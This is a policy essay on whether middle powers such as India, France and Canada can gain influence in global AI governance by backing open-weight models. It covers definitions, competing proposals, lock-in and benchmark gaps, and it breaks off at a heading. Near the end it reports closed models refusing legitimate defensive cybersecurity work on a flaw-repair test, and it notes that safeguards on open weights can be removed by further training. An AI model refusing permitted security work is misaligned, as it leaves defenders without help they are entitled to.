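# Middle powers, open-source AI models and global AI governance, with India as a case

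## What middle powers, open models and global AI governance mean

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of public services. Other countries buy access to these models, regulate their use and bear part of the risk, but have little say in how the companies make them. One proposal is that middle powers, states that rank below the two leaders but still have significant influence, should develop and support open models, which anyone can download and run. This would give them a say in how the world governs AI. The proposal's terms have no agreed definitions. Governments and scholars disagree about which states are middle powers, companies call very different things "open", and "global governance" can mean a summit communiqué or a treaty.

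### Middle powers

The sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero wrote of states between the great and the small, strong enough to stand without help from others. After the Second World War, Australian and Canadian diplomats used the label "middle power" to claim a role for their countries in the new United Nations. The term has never had an agreed definition, criteria or list of members, as Patrick notes in *The Middle Power Moment* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

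Scholars disagree about how to identify a middle power. Some rank states by population, wealth or arms, some go by how states describe themselves, and others look at how they behave. De Bhal (2023), in *Rethinking ‘middle powers’ as a category of practice*, finds problems with all three approaches. One ranking counts Britain, France and India among eight great powers and places the middle powers at roughly tenth to thirtieth, so a country could change category by dropping a single place. Another scholar classes India and Britain as middle powers. Going by self-description identifies few middle powers besides Australia and Canada, and some scholars dispute even those two. The behaviours said to distinguish middle powers are a preference for multilateral institutions, specialised diplomacy and the use of soft power, but nearly all states share them. De Bhal suggests studying how governments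 use the label, which they often do to set themselves apart from small states.

Which countries count as middle powers has also changed. Higgott (2026) writes that the term was once reserved for wealthy Western allies of the United States but now covers states such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, which hedge between the United States and China issue by issue. In *Middle Powers*, the outline of a Harvard research project, O'Sullivan, Mitter and Yusuf define middle powers partly as states that have placed themselves between the two countries without committing fully to either. Their thirteen case studies include India, Nigeria and Vietnam, but not Canada, France or the UK.

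Writers on AI have mostly used a narrower and simpler test. The policy analyst Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, defines middle powers as "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes them as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. It is unclear which economies count as "advanced". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* lists India among the "advanced economies" beside Japan and Canada, although Indian income per head is a small fraction of theirs. A strict reading would exclude India, along with Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, whose legislatures are considering some of the more demanding AI bills anywhere.

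*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, meaning no company that builds models among the most capable of their time. It must also have a market, regional influence or a record of regulation that gives it some say over how others use those models and what their makers must show. To apply this definition, the paper uses a computing threshold from a Californian law. A jurisdiction qualifies if, by 30 July 2026, no company based there had trained a general-purpose model with 10<sup>26</sup> or more arithmetic operations, according to published estimates.

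France easily meets Leicht's test but is a borderline case under the other one, because the French company Mistral trains its own general-purpose models. Canada is in the same position because of Cohere. Both companies' estimated computing power is below that test's threshold, so both countries count as middle powers for now. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Either company could cross it in a later training run and still be well behind the leaders, and it would then be odd to say that France or Canada had stopped being a middle power.

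The UK is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so one could say that Britain hosts a frontier developer, based on where the researchers work. Schwab and colleagues still include the UK in their sample. That makes sense if the developer is the American parent company, which bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, according to Chatham House. The British government can regulate what happens in London, but the parent company in California owns DeepMind and makes the final decisions about its strategy.

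The European Union is not a state, but it belongs in the group because it makes law for a very large market. That law also stretches the definition, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, including American ones, as a condition of selling in Europe. India is not an "advanced economy" on a strict reading, but it easily meets the test of position because it has no frontier developer, an enormous market and its own rules. Its government may not accept the label, however. Patrick observes that India sees itself as an inevitable great power, and that France and the UK may also aspire to a higher status.

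Defining middle powers by their position suits the question of open models better, because it captures the problem the proposal is meant to relieve, which is having to govern technology that others build. Sharing that position does not mean these states want the same things. *Whose Middle Power Moment?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), warns that coalitions built on an unexamined idea of middle powers risk becoming "partnerships of misrecognition", in which the same words hide different expectations.

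### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through thousands of chips and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. The weights then determine how the model responds. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can change the model, raise the price or cut off a customer, and its government can order it to do so. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls.

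The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines without telling the developer. They can also test it at length, study its inner workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small body of their own material, for instance to improve its Swahili or its answers on tax law. They can share copies, altered or not, as far as the licence allows, and licences differ a good deal. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but neither the EU nor the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, recognises the model as open source, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Whatever the licence says, the developer has no practical way to remove a downloaded copy from a ministry's servers.

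Someone who has a model's weights, but not its training data and the necessary computing power, cannot retrain it from scratch, check what it learned from, or build its successor. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and an account of its methods, but withheld the training data. Users soon found that the model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Someone with the weights may be able to remove that behavior with further training, but finding out what other behaviors the model learned is much harder.

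An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers must provide "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but they need not release the data itself. Critics object that data is to AI what source code is to ordinary software, since the weights are a statistical digest of it. Defenders cite privacy, copyright and consent as reasons not to require its release. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "fully open source" for releases that include the data, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Even with a complete release, the right to rebuild a large model is of little use to someone who cannot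 pay for the computing power to train it.

Companies have reason to blur these distinctions. Many claims of openness meet only some of the four freedoms, and *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) reports accusations of "open washing", in which a firm gains a reputation for openness without giving up much. The paper also notes that even partly open resources can lower costs, spread skills and move technology between firms. A government may need only the weights to run a working service, but it needs much more to audit what a model has learned or to build the next one. The phrase "open model" covers both weights-only releases and these fuller ones.

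### The AI stack and sovereign AI

A model is one of several layers that an AI service needs. Engineers call these layers the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres, data, models, software tools and, at the top, the applications that people use.

Suppose a labour ministry wants an AI assistant to help its caseworkers answer questions about benefits. It downloads an open-weight model, installs it on servers in a government data centre, fine-tunes it on its own guidance and past enquiries, and pays a local firm to build the program that caseworkers use. The ministry now controls the application, its data and its copy of the model, and citizens' questions stay in the data centre. But the servers' chips probably come from Nvidia, an American company, and their replacements probably will too. The ministry will also get a better version of the model only if the foreign developer chooses to publish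 one. If the ministry instead rents servers from an American cloud company, that company can turn the service off. Most countries outside the United States and China rely almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing, according to Chatham House.

Governments discuss these dependences as questions of sovereign AI. Chatham House defines the term as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, but almost any policy could fit that definition. A sharper test is whether a state can develop, adapt or run AI that no foreign government or company can switch off. The imaginary ministry passes this test for running and adapting its model, but not for developing one, and only while its hardware lasts. Japan's government has backed an industrial consortium that is training models for robots. The consortium has strong domestic data and engineering,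 but it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and, as Brookings points out, will remain exposed to American jurisdiction over them.

No country controls every layer of AI technology, and Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China because the supply chains are too entangled. It judges reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" for middle powers than reliance on foreign closed ones, but still calls it a dependence. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, would extend openness to tools, datasets and the tests that developers use to compare models, so that states gain some choice at several layers.

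### Forms of AI governance

AI governance is the body of rules and institutions that steer how people build, release and use AI. National law is its most forceful form, since a regulator can fine those who break it or shut them out of the market. EU law has similar force across the member states. Laws with the same aim can still differ. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. Schwab and colleagues show that a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore meet the EU's threshold but not South Korea's. Much of what middle powers have issued is guidance with no legal penalty behind it, but guidance can still influence what firms do. A Japanese expert told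 the same researchers that firms take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

Governments can agree on voluntary declarations more easily and quickly because they give up little by signing, and a signatory that ignores one faces embarrassment at most. In 2023, for example, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on principles for the most advanced AI systems through the Hiroshima Process.

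Technical standards specify which tests to run, what to record and in what format. Specialist bodies write them, and companies are free to ignore them until a law or a large customer refers to them. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an officially published European standard is presumed to comply with the law. As of mid-2026, no such standard existed for general-purpose models.

A binding treaty commits states to one another under international law, and each state must then implement it domestically. The only one on AI so far is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The first ten signatories in September 2024 included the United States, the UK and the EU (Eunews, 2024), and there were 21 by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect only three to four months after five signatories, including at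 least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU's ratification in May 2026 counts towards the five but not towards the three member states. In June 2026, neither China nor India appeared in the Dutch government's treaty database, which records signatures and ratifications. The convention covers AI systems in general, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that it creates no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models.

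A global framework would be a set of rules or institutions, legally binding or not, that most states accept, including the United States and China. Those two countries' participation would distinguish it from the existing forms. Indian and EU laws apply when a model reaches the local market, whereas rules accepted by both the United States and China could apply where the training happens. Each of the two could also limit its own companies with less fear that the other was racing ahead, provided that someone could check compliance. With shared definitions, developers would no longer face different thresholds in Europe and Korea. A common institution could also collect reports of failures from many countries. None of the instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined creates a body to do this, so there is no shared body to receive reports of faults that become visible only across several models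 or deployments.

Wide membership would not be enough to put the United States and China under the same AI rules. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, while Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, according to Brookings. Kazakhstan has joined both, but neither group applies common rules to the United States and China.

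## The proposal and the argument behind it

Supporters of the proposal argue that backing open models would give middle powers more bargaining power. With open models to fall back on, these countries would depend less on American and Chinese companies, and they could negotiate rules from a stronger position because they could refuse a bad offer. Since mid-2025, several groups of researchers, a think tank and the president of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, have published versions of this idea. Canada has adopted part of it as policy.

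The versions of the proposal are meant to bring different benefits, which supporters often conflate. One is economic value, with firms and public services getting more done with AI and more of the profit staying in the country. Another is independence from foreign suppliers and their governments. The most ambitious is influence over worldwide rules, including those for frontier developers.

A country can have one of these benefits without the others. A software firm that builds a profitable product on a rented American model creates economic value but no independence. A ministry that runs a small open-weight model on its own servers has some independence but gains no influence over American AI companies. The EU has influence without much independence. Brookings notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without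 independent capability "dependence management".

### Carney's speech at Davos

Much of the proposal's political language comes from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. In *Davos 2026*, a January speech to the World Economic Forum, Carney (2026) argued that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He said that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger state negotiates from weakness and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating. Middle powers could create a "third path", he argued, by acting together.

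Two of Carney's other points reappear in the AI proposals. He said that countries can build resilience more cheaply together than by each building its own fortress, and that they "earn the right to principled stands by reducing their vulnerability to retaliation". The proposal for open models depends on this second link, between independence and influence.

Carney said little about AI itself in the speech. He said that Canada was working with "like-minded democracies" so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). He did not mention open models. Emerson (2026) points out in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and why this has become a global necessity* that Carney did not outline how his idea would work in practice. In an address to the Australian parliament on 5 March, Carney named digital and AI policy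 as one of five areas where coalitions could form.

Carney favours a different coalition for each issue, which makes it easier to start because members don't have to agree on everything. But a global framework on AI needs China, which a coalition of like-minded democracies would exclude. Even if such a coalition built a model together, it would still have most of the diplomatic work to do.

### Four versions of the proposal

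The versions differ most over whether middle powers should build large models at all. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source*, published in February 2026, argues that they should not, because a model that a government built from scratch would fall behind the frontier within months and the country would still rely on foreign chips and cloud services. Guy Ward-Jackson, the paper's lead author, called national frontier models "a distraction for most governments" in a statement from the institute.

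The institute would rather governments spend the money on the layers around the model. They would fine-tune existing open models, pay people to maintain widely used open software, publish good datasets and write benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI system can do. They might still produce a national model by adapting a foreign one, but mainly to train engineers who can then adapt whichever model is best next year.

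The institute mainly promises economic value, because it expects most of the gains from AI to go to those who use models. It also promises a limited form of independence it calls "sovereign capability", a country's practical ability to obtain, adapt and run AI on its own terms while others control the chips and the frontier models.

Middle powers would gain influence partly by contributing to international open-source projects and partly by buying AI together. Suppose health regulators in a dozen countries agreed on one benchmark for AI that reads cancer scans. Their hospitals could then buy jointly, and a company that wanted the contract would have to do well on the benchmark. This would give the countries some influence over the products they buy, but not over how an American or Chinese company trains its next model. In any case, the institute does not want governments to treat benchmarks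 mainly as safety tools.

Jacob Taylor of Brookings and Joshua Tan of the research group Metagov do want middle powers to build models, provided they do it together. In an October 2025 article that ran in the Taipei Times, they propose an international lab with public and private backers. The lab would carry out pre-training, the long and costly first phase of training, and give the resulting models away. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere could then shift up to 70 per cent of their pre-training budgets to adapting models and getting them to users.

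The proposal's precedent is Airbus. In the late 1960s, European aircraft makers were each too small to compete with Boeing, so governments pooled money and divided the work. Britain came to make the wings, Germany the fuselage and Spain the tail. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to propose a "Public AI Company". Each country would nominate an organisation, such as Mistral in France or a national supercomputing centre in Spain. The company would coordinate the training of shared models, and the national organisations would adapt them to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes under their own flags. The brief lists ten countries as possible participants, but not India.

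The proposed company would need a source of income, because it would give its models away. Tan, Jackson and colleagues admit that open source is "a mode of production, not a business model". Their company would sell access to models running on its own systems, and would start with existing open models before training an expensive one. Using a free model also costs money. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, list computing power, further training, deployment and oversight as requirements, and say that only a few actors can currently provide them. They conclude that open models need public infrastructure and institutions alongside them.

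Taylor and Tan mainly promise independence, which they call "autonomy and resilience", and offer no rules for frontier developers. They present shared infrastructure as international cooperation without "painstaking negotiations and intricate treaties".

A third plan is more ambitious about both the models and the influence they would bring. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a partnership of states build models that compete at the frontier. Its 29 signatories come from the Montreal AI research institute Mila, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions. One signatory, K. VijayRaghavan, was principal scientific adviser to the Indian government.

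The blueprint is for "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computing power but cannot keep up with frontier AI alone. These countries become dependent on American or Chinese systems if they adopt them, but their economies and armed forces fall behind if they don't. Under the blueprint, they would share the cost of training a model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument on the OECD's website, compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. A book costs the same to write however many people read it, and countries can likewise split the cost of training and each pay for their own use.

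Abecassis and colleagues reject the cheaper option of adopting other people's open models, partly because licences can restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, rules out most military applications. Their bigger concern is that once open-weight models become capable enough to help with serious attacks, national security agencies in the countries that build them will probably press to stop their release. Countries that had relied on free releases would then fall further behind.

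The disagreement with the Tony Blair Institute depends on whether American and Chinese companies will keep publishing strong models. If they do, the institute's plan is much cheaper, but if they stop, countries that follow it will have skilled engineers but ageing models.

Of the four versions, the blueprint promises members the most influence. Its signatories say that a shared frontier capability would make members "rule-makers in global AI governance", and that even a partnership that did not lead the field would strengthen its members in negotiations and help to prevent the United States or China from setting rules alone. But the models would not necessarily be open, because the founding members would decide whether to publish them, license them or keep them on central servers. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. The choice matters because the partnership could refuse to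 license a model, but could not withhold one after publishing its weights.

Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, puts openness at the centre of the plan. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) called for "a middle-power, open-source coalition" in June, soon after the US government alarmed other countries by temporarily cutting off two Anthropic models. He argues that open models let governments own the infrastructure they build on and let anyone look inside the models, and he promises independence and public accountability. He also hopes that the public can shape and govern AI more broadly, but he does not explain how a coalition would lead to rules that American and Chinese companies would have to follow.

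Mozilla has an interest in the outcome because it makes open-source AI tools and invests in technology companies. It also works with institutions that back other versions. In March 2026, the Montreal institute Mila (2026) announced a partnership with Mozilla on open-source and sovereign AI, so Mila now supports both an explicitly open effort and a blueprint that leaves openness undecided.

Surman counts on Canada to lead. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in June 2026, the government promises that the country will lead a global effort to "invest in and sustain open-source AI development in the public interest". In February, Canada had already launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany, under which the partners are to use common AI models and share digital infrastructure.

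The same strategy promises to support Canadian companies that build models and to help them export. The government links these companies to power, writing that when Canadian champions succeed abroad, Canada gains "the leverage to protect Canadian interests". The benefits it lists for open source are instead faster adoption, resilience, competition and systems that reflect Canadian needs. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada joins the movement to make AI more open source*, reports a further criticism from Jaxson Khan, who runs an AI consultancy, that the pledge needed "more specificity" about its goals. The strategy puts 500 million Canadian dollars into a fund for growing technology companies, but gives no comparable detail on how Canada will champion open source.

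### Lock-in, and the difference between adopting and shaping

American and Chinese companies already give capable models away, so a middle power could download them. The Tony Blair Institute warns that a country that does this could still become tied to a foreign supplier, through either vertical or horizontal lock-in.

Vertical lock-in is dependence that extends from an AI model to the cloud service and chips it runs on. Engineers often tune a model to run best on particular software and hardware, and a cloud company may offer it ready to use. A ministry with few engineers will probably take the offer. Its data then builds up on that company's cloud, its staff learn that company's tools, and moving elsewhere gets more expensive every year. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.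 Customers still pay for the cloud service, even though DeepSeek publishes the model weights for free.

Horizontal lock-in develops in the applications built on a model, and it can affect even a country that runs everything on its own servers. If thousands of local tax, banking and health applications relied on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, replacing it would mean testing and partly rewriting each of them. Alibaba's decisions about the next version would therefore affect the whole economy. This risk already concerns Chinese models more than American ones. When the institute published its paper, Chinese models accounted for about 50 to 60 per cent of new adoption of open models and American ones for 25 to 30 per cent.

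A country that only downloads open-weight models has no say in what the next one looks like or whether there will be one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, writes that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". That is a little too strong, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever a developer such as Alibaba decides.

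The Tony Blair Institute therefore distinguishes between consuming open models and shaping the tools, data and standards around them. One of its examples is scikit-learn, a free toolkit for machine learning that began in French public research. People download it about 150 million times a month, and its maintainers have convinced the French government that such tools deserve long-term public funding. The maintainers of such a tool decide what it supports and how it works, and users around the world adapt. France gained that influence without training a large language model. Belli (2026) argues more generally, in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, that countries can exercise influence without full control.

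Ukraine falls somewhere in between. It is fine-tuning a national language model from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, defends the choice in a foreword to the institute's paper, writing that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Ukraine does control the adaptation, the data and the services built on them, but Google decides whether to publish another Gemma and under what licence.

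The institute says its strategy will be worthwhile even if the gap between open and closed models widens. This is plausible for economic value, because a two-year-old model can still sort tax forms and the engineers who adapted it can adapt other things. The claim is less convincing for influence. If foreign companies stop publishing strong models, a country whose tools and skills are all built around those models will have little to bargain with.

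### The argument in four premises

None of the four versions contains the whole argument from open models to worldwide rules. The ones that are committed to open models stop short of rules for frontier developers, and the blueprint, which does promise a hand in global rules, may not involve open models. Put together from its parts, the argument has four premises:

1. Middle powers can build or sustain open models that matter, meaning models good enough for governments and firms to use in place of closed ones.
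2. Such models give middle powers leverage: the ability to change what frontier developers or their governments do by offering, withholding or doing without something those parties value.
3. Middle powers can turn that leverage into rules that reach frontier developers, including those in the United States and China.
4. Releasing models openly does not defeat those rules.

If all four premises are true, middle powers can gain a real say in how the world governs AI by backing open models. But the argument depends on every premise, so it can be unlikely to hold even if each one is plausible. As an illustration, if each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 per cent.

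A government may have good reasons to pay for an open model even if it doubts most of this argument. Ukraine, for example, will get its digital services whether or not countries sign a treaty. The full argument matters when a government justifies the spending by the influence it will bring.

Middle powers might fail to build a good open model, even if having one would have given them strong bargaining power. The members of a coalition might quarrel over who hosts the data centre and produce a model that nobody wants. Brookings says Europe's member states already compete over where to put computing power, whose national champion should lead and who should pay. Tan, Jackson and colleagues complain of publicly funded models "that are not actually being used". The word "sustain" in the premise also allows for a more modest effort, in which middle powers maintain and adapt models that others have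 released. This is easier, but it works only while others keep releasing models.

Building an excellent open model would not guarantee a coalition leverage. Even if half the world adopted the model, American and Chinese companies could download it too, and the coalition could not take it back. The comparison with Airbus fails here because Airbus can refuse to sell someone an aeroplane. Any leverage would have to come from a government's ability to reject a bad contract for a closed model because it has a good open one. The further the closed model is ahead, the less that option is worth. Countries that contributed nothing would have the same option, and so would a country that used a free Chinese model.

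Governments with leverage might also use it to seek lower prices, guaranteed access or a new data centre rather than worldwide rules. These benefits are easier to show to voters than a clause in an international agreement. Governments might disagree about which rules they want, or Washington might offer its partners reliable access but refuse to discuss limits on training. Leicht goes further and argues, in Schwab and colleagues' summary, that regulation by middle powers never did much to constrain frontier development and is now counterproductive, and that the drive for sovereignty keeps these states on a "permanent periphery". If he is right, they would do better to bargain for access than to hold out for rules.

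Finally, middle powers could secure global rules that their own open-weight models violate. Suppose a global framework required developers to maintain safeguards against misuse and to withdraw any model that proved dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and a user with modest skills may be able to remove the safeguards by further training. The coalition would have to ask for an exemption, stop publishing its most capable models, or argue for rules that apply mainly before release.

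Surman believes that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults. This is a good answer to secrecy, although the Tony Blair Institute cautions that people cannot audit an AI model line by line as they can software code. Openness does not help with recalling a model, because an outsider who finds a dangerous fault after publication can warn users but cannot make them delete their copies.

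## Whether middle powers can build open models that matter

The first premise requires open models that matter. A model could matter because it is nearly as capable as the best closed models, because it is the best one available for some languages or tasks, or because people trust it with work they would not give to an American or Chinese model. As of December 2026, no middle power has an open model close to the frontier, but a few have models useful for particular tasks. The case for trusted models is stronger, although it depends a good deal on licences and on who owns the servers.

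### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights were published. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to the company's *AI Trends*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different exam papers.

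On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Earlier open models lagged by similar amounts on the day they were released: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95.

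These figures probably understate how far open models lag by a little because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The difference was 8 points on its index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which uses the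 UK AI Security Institute's own tests of hacking skill, gives four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

How far open models seem to trail depends heavily on the test. If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score will then overstate its ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

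Something similar happened in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, a separate score for comparing current models. After the revision, 60 per cent of the index came from tests with private questions or hidden answers. The best open model went from 3 points behind the best closed one to 12 points behind. The company also made several of the tests harder, so secrecy may not explain the whole change.

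Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on that index were uneven. It scored 37 per cent on a very hard 1,000-question exam, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68, and 34 per cent on scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63. But it beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done through a computer's command line.

Three months is therefore an optimistic estimate of the gap, which may be closer to nine months on private tests. Either gap would be tolerable for most office work, since the best closed models of early 2026 could already summarise case files and write software. A gap is a bigger problem for a government trying to defend its networks against attackers who have the newest systems. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

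All of these figures describe Chinese and American models. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from Chinese companies. The two highest-scoring models from outside China came from Google and Nvidia.

### The best open model from a middle power

The strongest candidate is Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, which launched it on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design makes a large model much cheaper to run. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

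An early version of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on the old Intelligence Index. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that it was the best model from outside the United States and China but ranked behind open models from four Chinese companies. The final version scored 26 on the revised index, tenth among the 23 models that Maier compared. The score fell because the tests changed, since Mistral had improved the model in the meantime.

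| Model | Country | Weights public | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Since 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Since 29 October | 26 |

The first four rows come from Artificial Analysis in late October and the last from Maier, who used a slightly later version of the same index. Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, outscored every model whose weights were public at the time. A government choosing on ability alone would have picked Haiku over Large 4.

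Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, and that claim was fair for about a week. On FrontierCode, which tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3 per cent, a difference of about half a task out of 132. When Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own software, a version of that DeepSeek model scored 28 per cent.

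On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral's Large 4 scored 41 per cent, one percentage point more than GLM-5.3. Mistral's comparison left out Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public. That model had already scored 67 per cent in Artificial Analysis' tests, and Moonshot published it six days after Large 4 came out.

Mistral reports that its Large 4 model roughly tied with GLM-5.3 on an index of coding agents while using 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. Fewer tokens mean less computing, which matters to a ministry with a fixed number of servers.

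So a company in a middle power can build an open model that competes with good Chinese ones, though not with the best. France is also an unusual middle power. Canada's Cohere released an open model, Tiny Aya, in February 2026, but it is small. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes it among the ten or so releases it covers. India has also begun to release open models.

Middle powers do worse on adoption than on test scores. According to the Tony Blair Institute's February figures, models from France, Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and all other countries except China and the United States together account for 10 to 25 per cent of new adoption. Interconnects calls open-model adoption "brutally concentrated". Because users cluster on very few models, a lower-ranked one is very unlikely to gain a large share.

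### Languages, special tasks and trust

A model well behind the frontier could still be the best one for people who speak less common languages. Most text on the internet is in a handful of languages, and developers in California or Hangzhou have little commercial reason to collect more Romansh or Wolof. Their models also tend to split words in these languages into more tokens, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. A national team can gather better text, and sometimes has lawful access to archives and public records that a foreign company would struggle to get.

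Training a model on a language does not guarantee that it will be the best model in that language. Maier notes that Mistral used data in more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. But a stronger closed model trained on much less Estonian might still give an Estonian accountant better advice, because it is better at accounting. Estonian accountants could test this by comparing answers without knowing which model produced them. National models probably have their best chance in small languages and dialects, and in narrow tasks that depend on local records.

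Trust has become an easier selling point since Anthropic suspended two models in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. These businesses can run the model on their own machines.

Large 4's licence limits this. Anyone may download, modify and use the model commercially, but Maier points out that a company offering it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. A health ministry that runs the model in its own data centre doesn't need one. But if a dozen small ministries share a local cloud provider, that provider must first reach an agreement with Mistral, in Paris.

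It is harder to trust what a model has learned. Mistral advertises "clear lineage from inception to release", but outsiders cannot check this without the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness, called Mistral's previous family of models "lightweight on openness" in December 2025. Few developers do much better. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its own openness scale that month, none of the models it graded got full marks.

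A national cybersecurity agency that urgently needs to fix its software may prefer a weaker model that will do the work to a stronger one that refuses. In one cybersecurity test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82 per cent, while several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero because they refused. Maier rightly says that this partly measures refusal policy rather than skill. On a broader index of defensive security work, Mistral's own chart shows two Chinese open models ahead of Large 4.

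### Training from scratch

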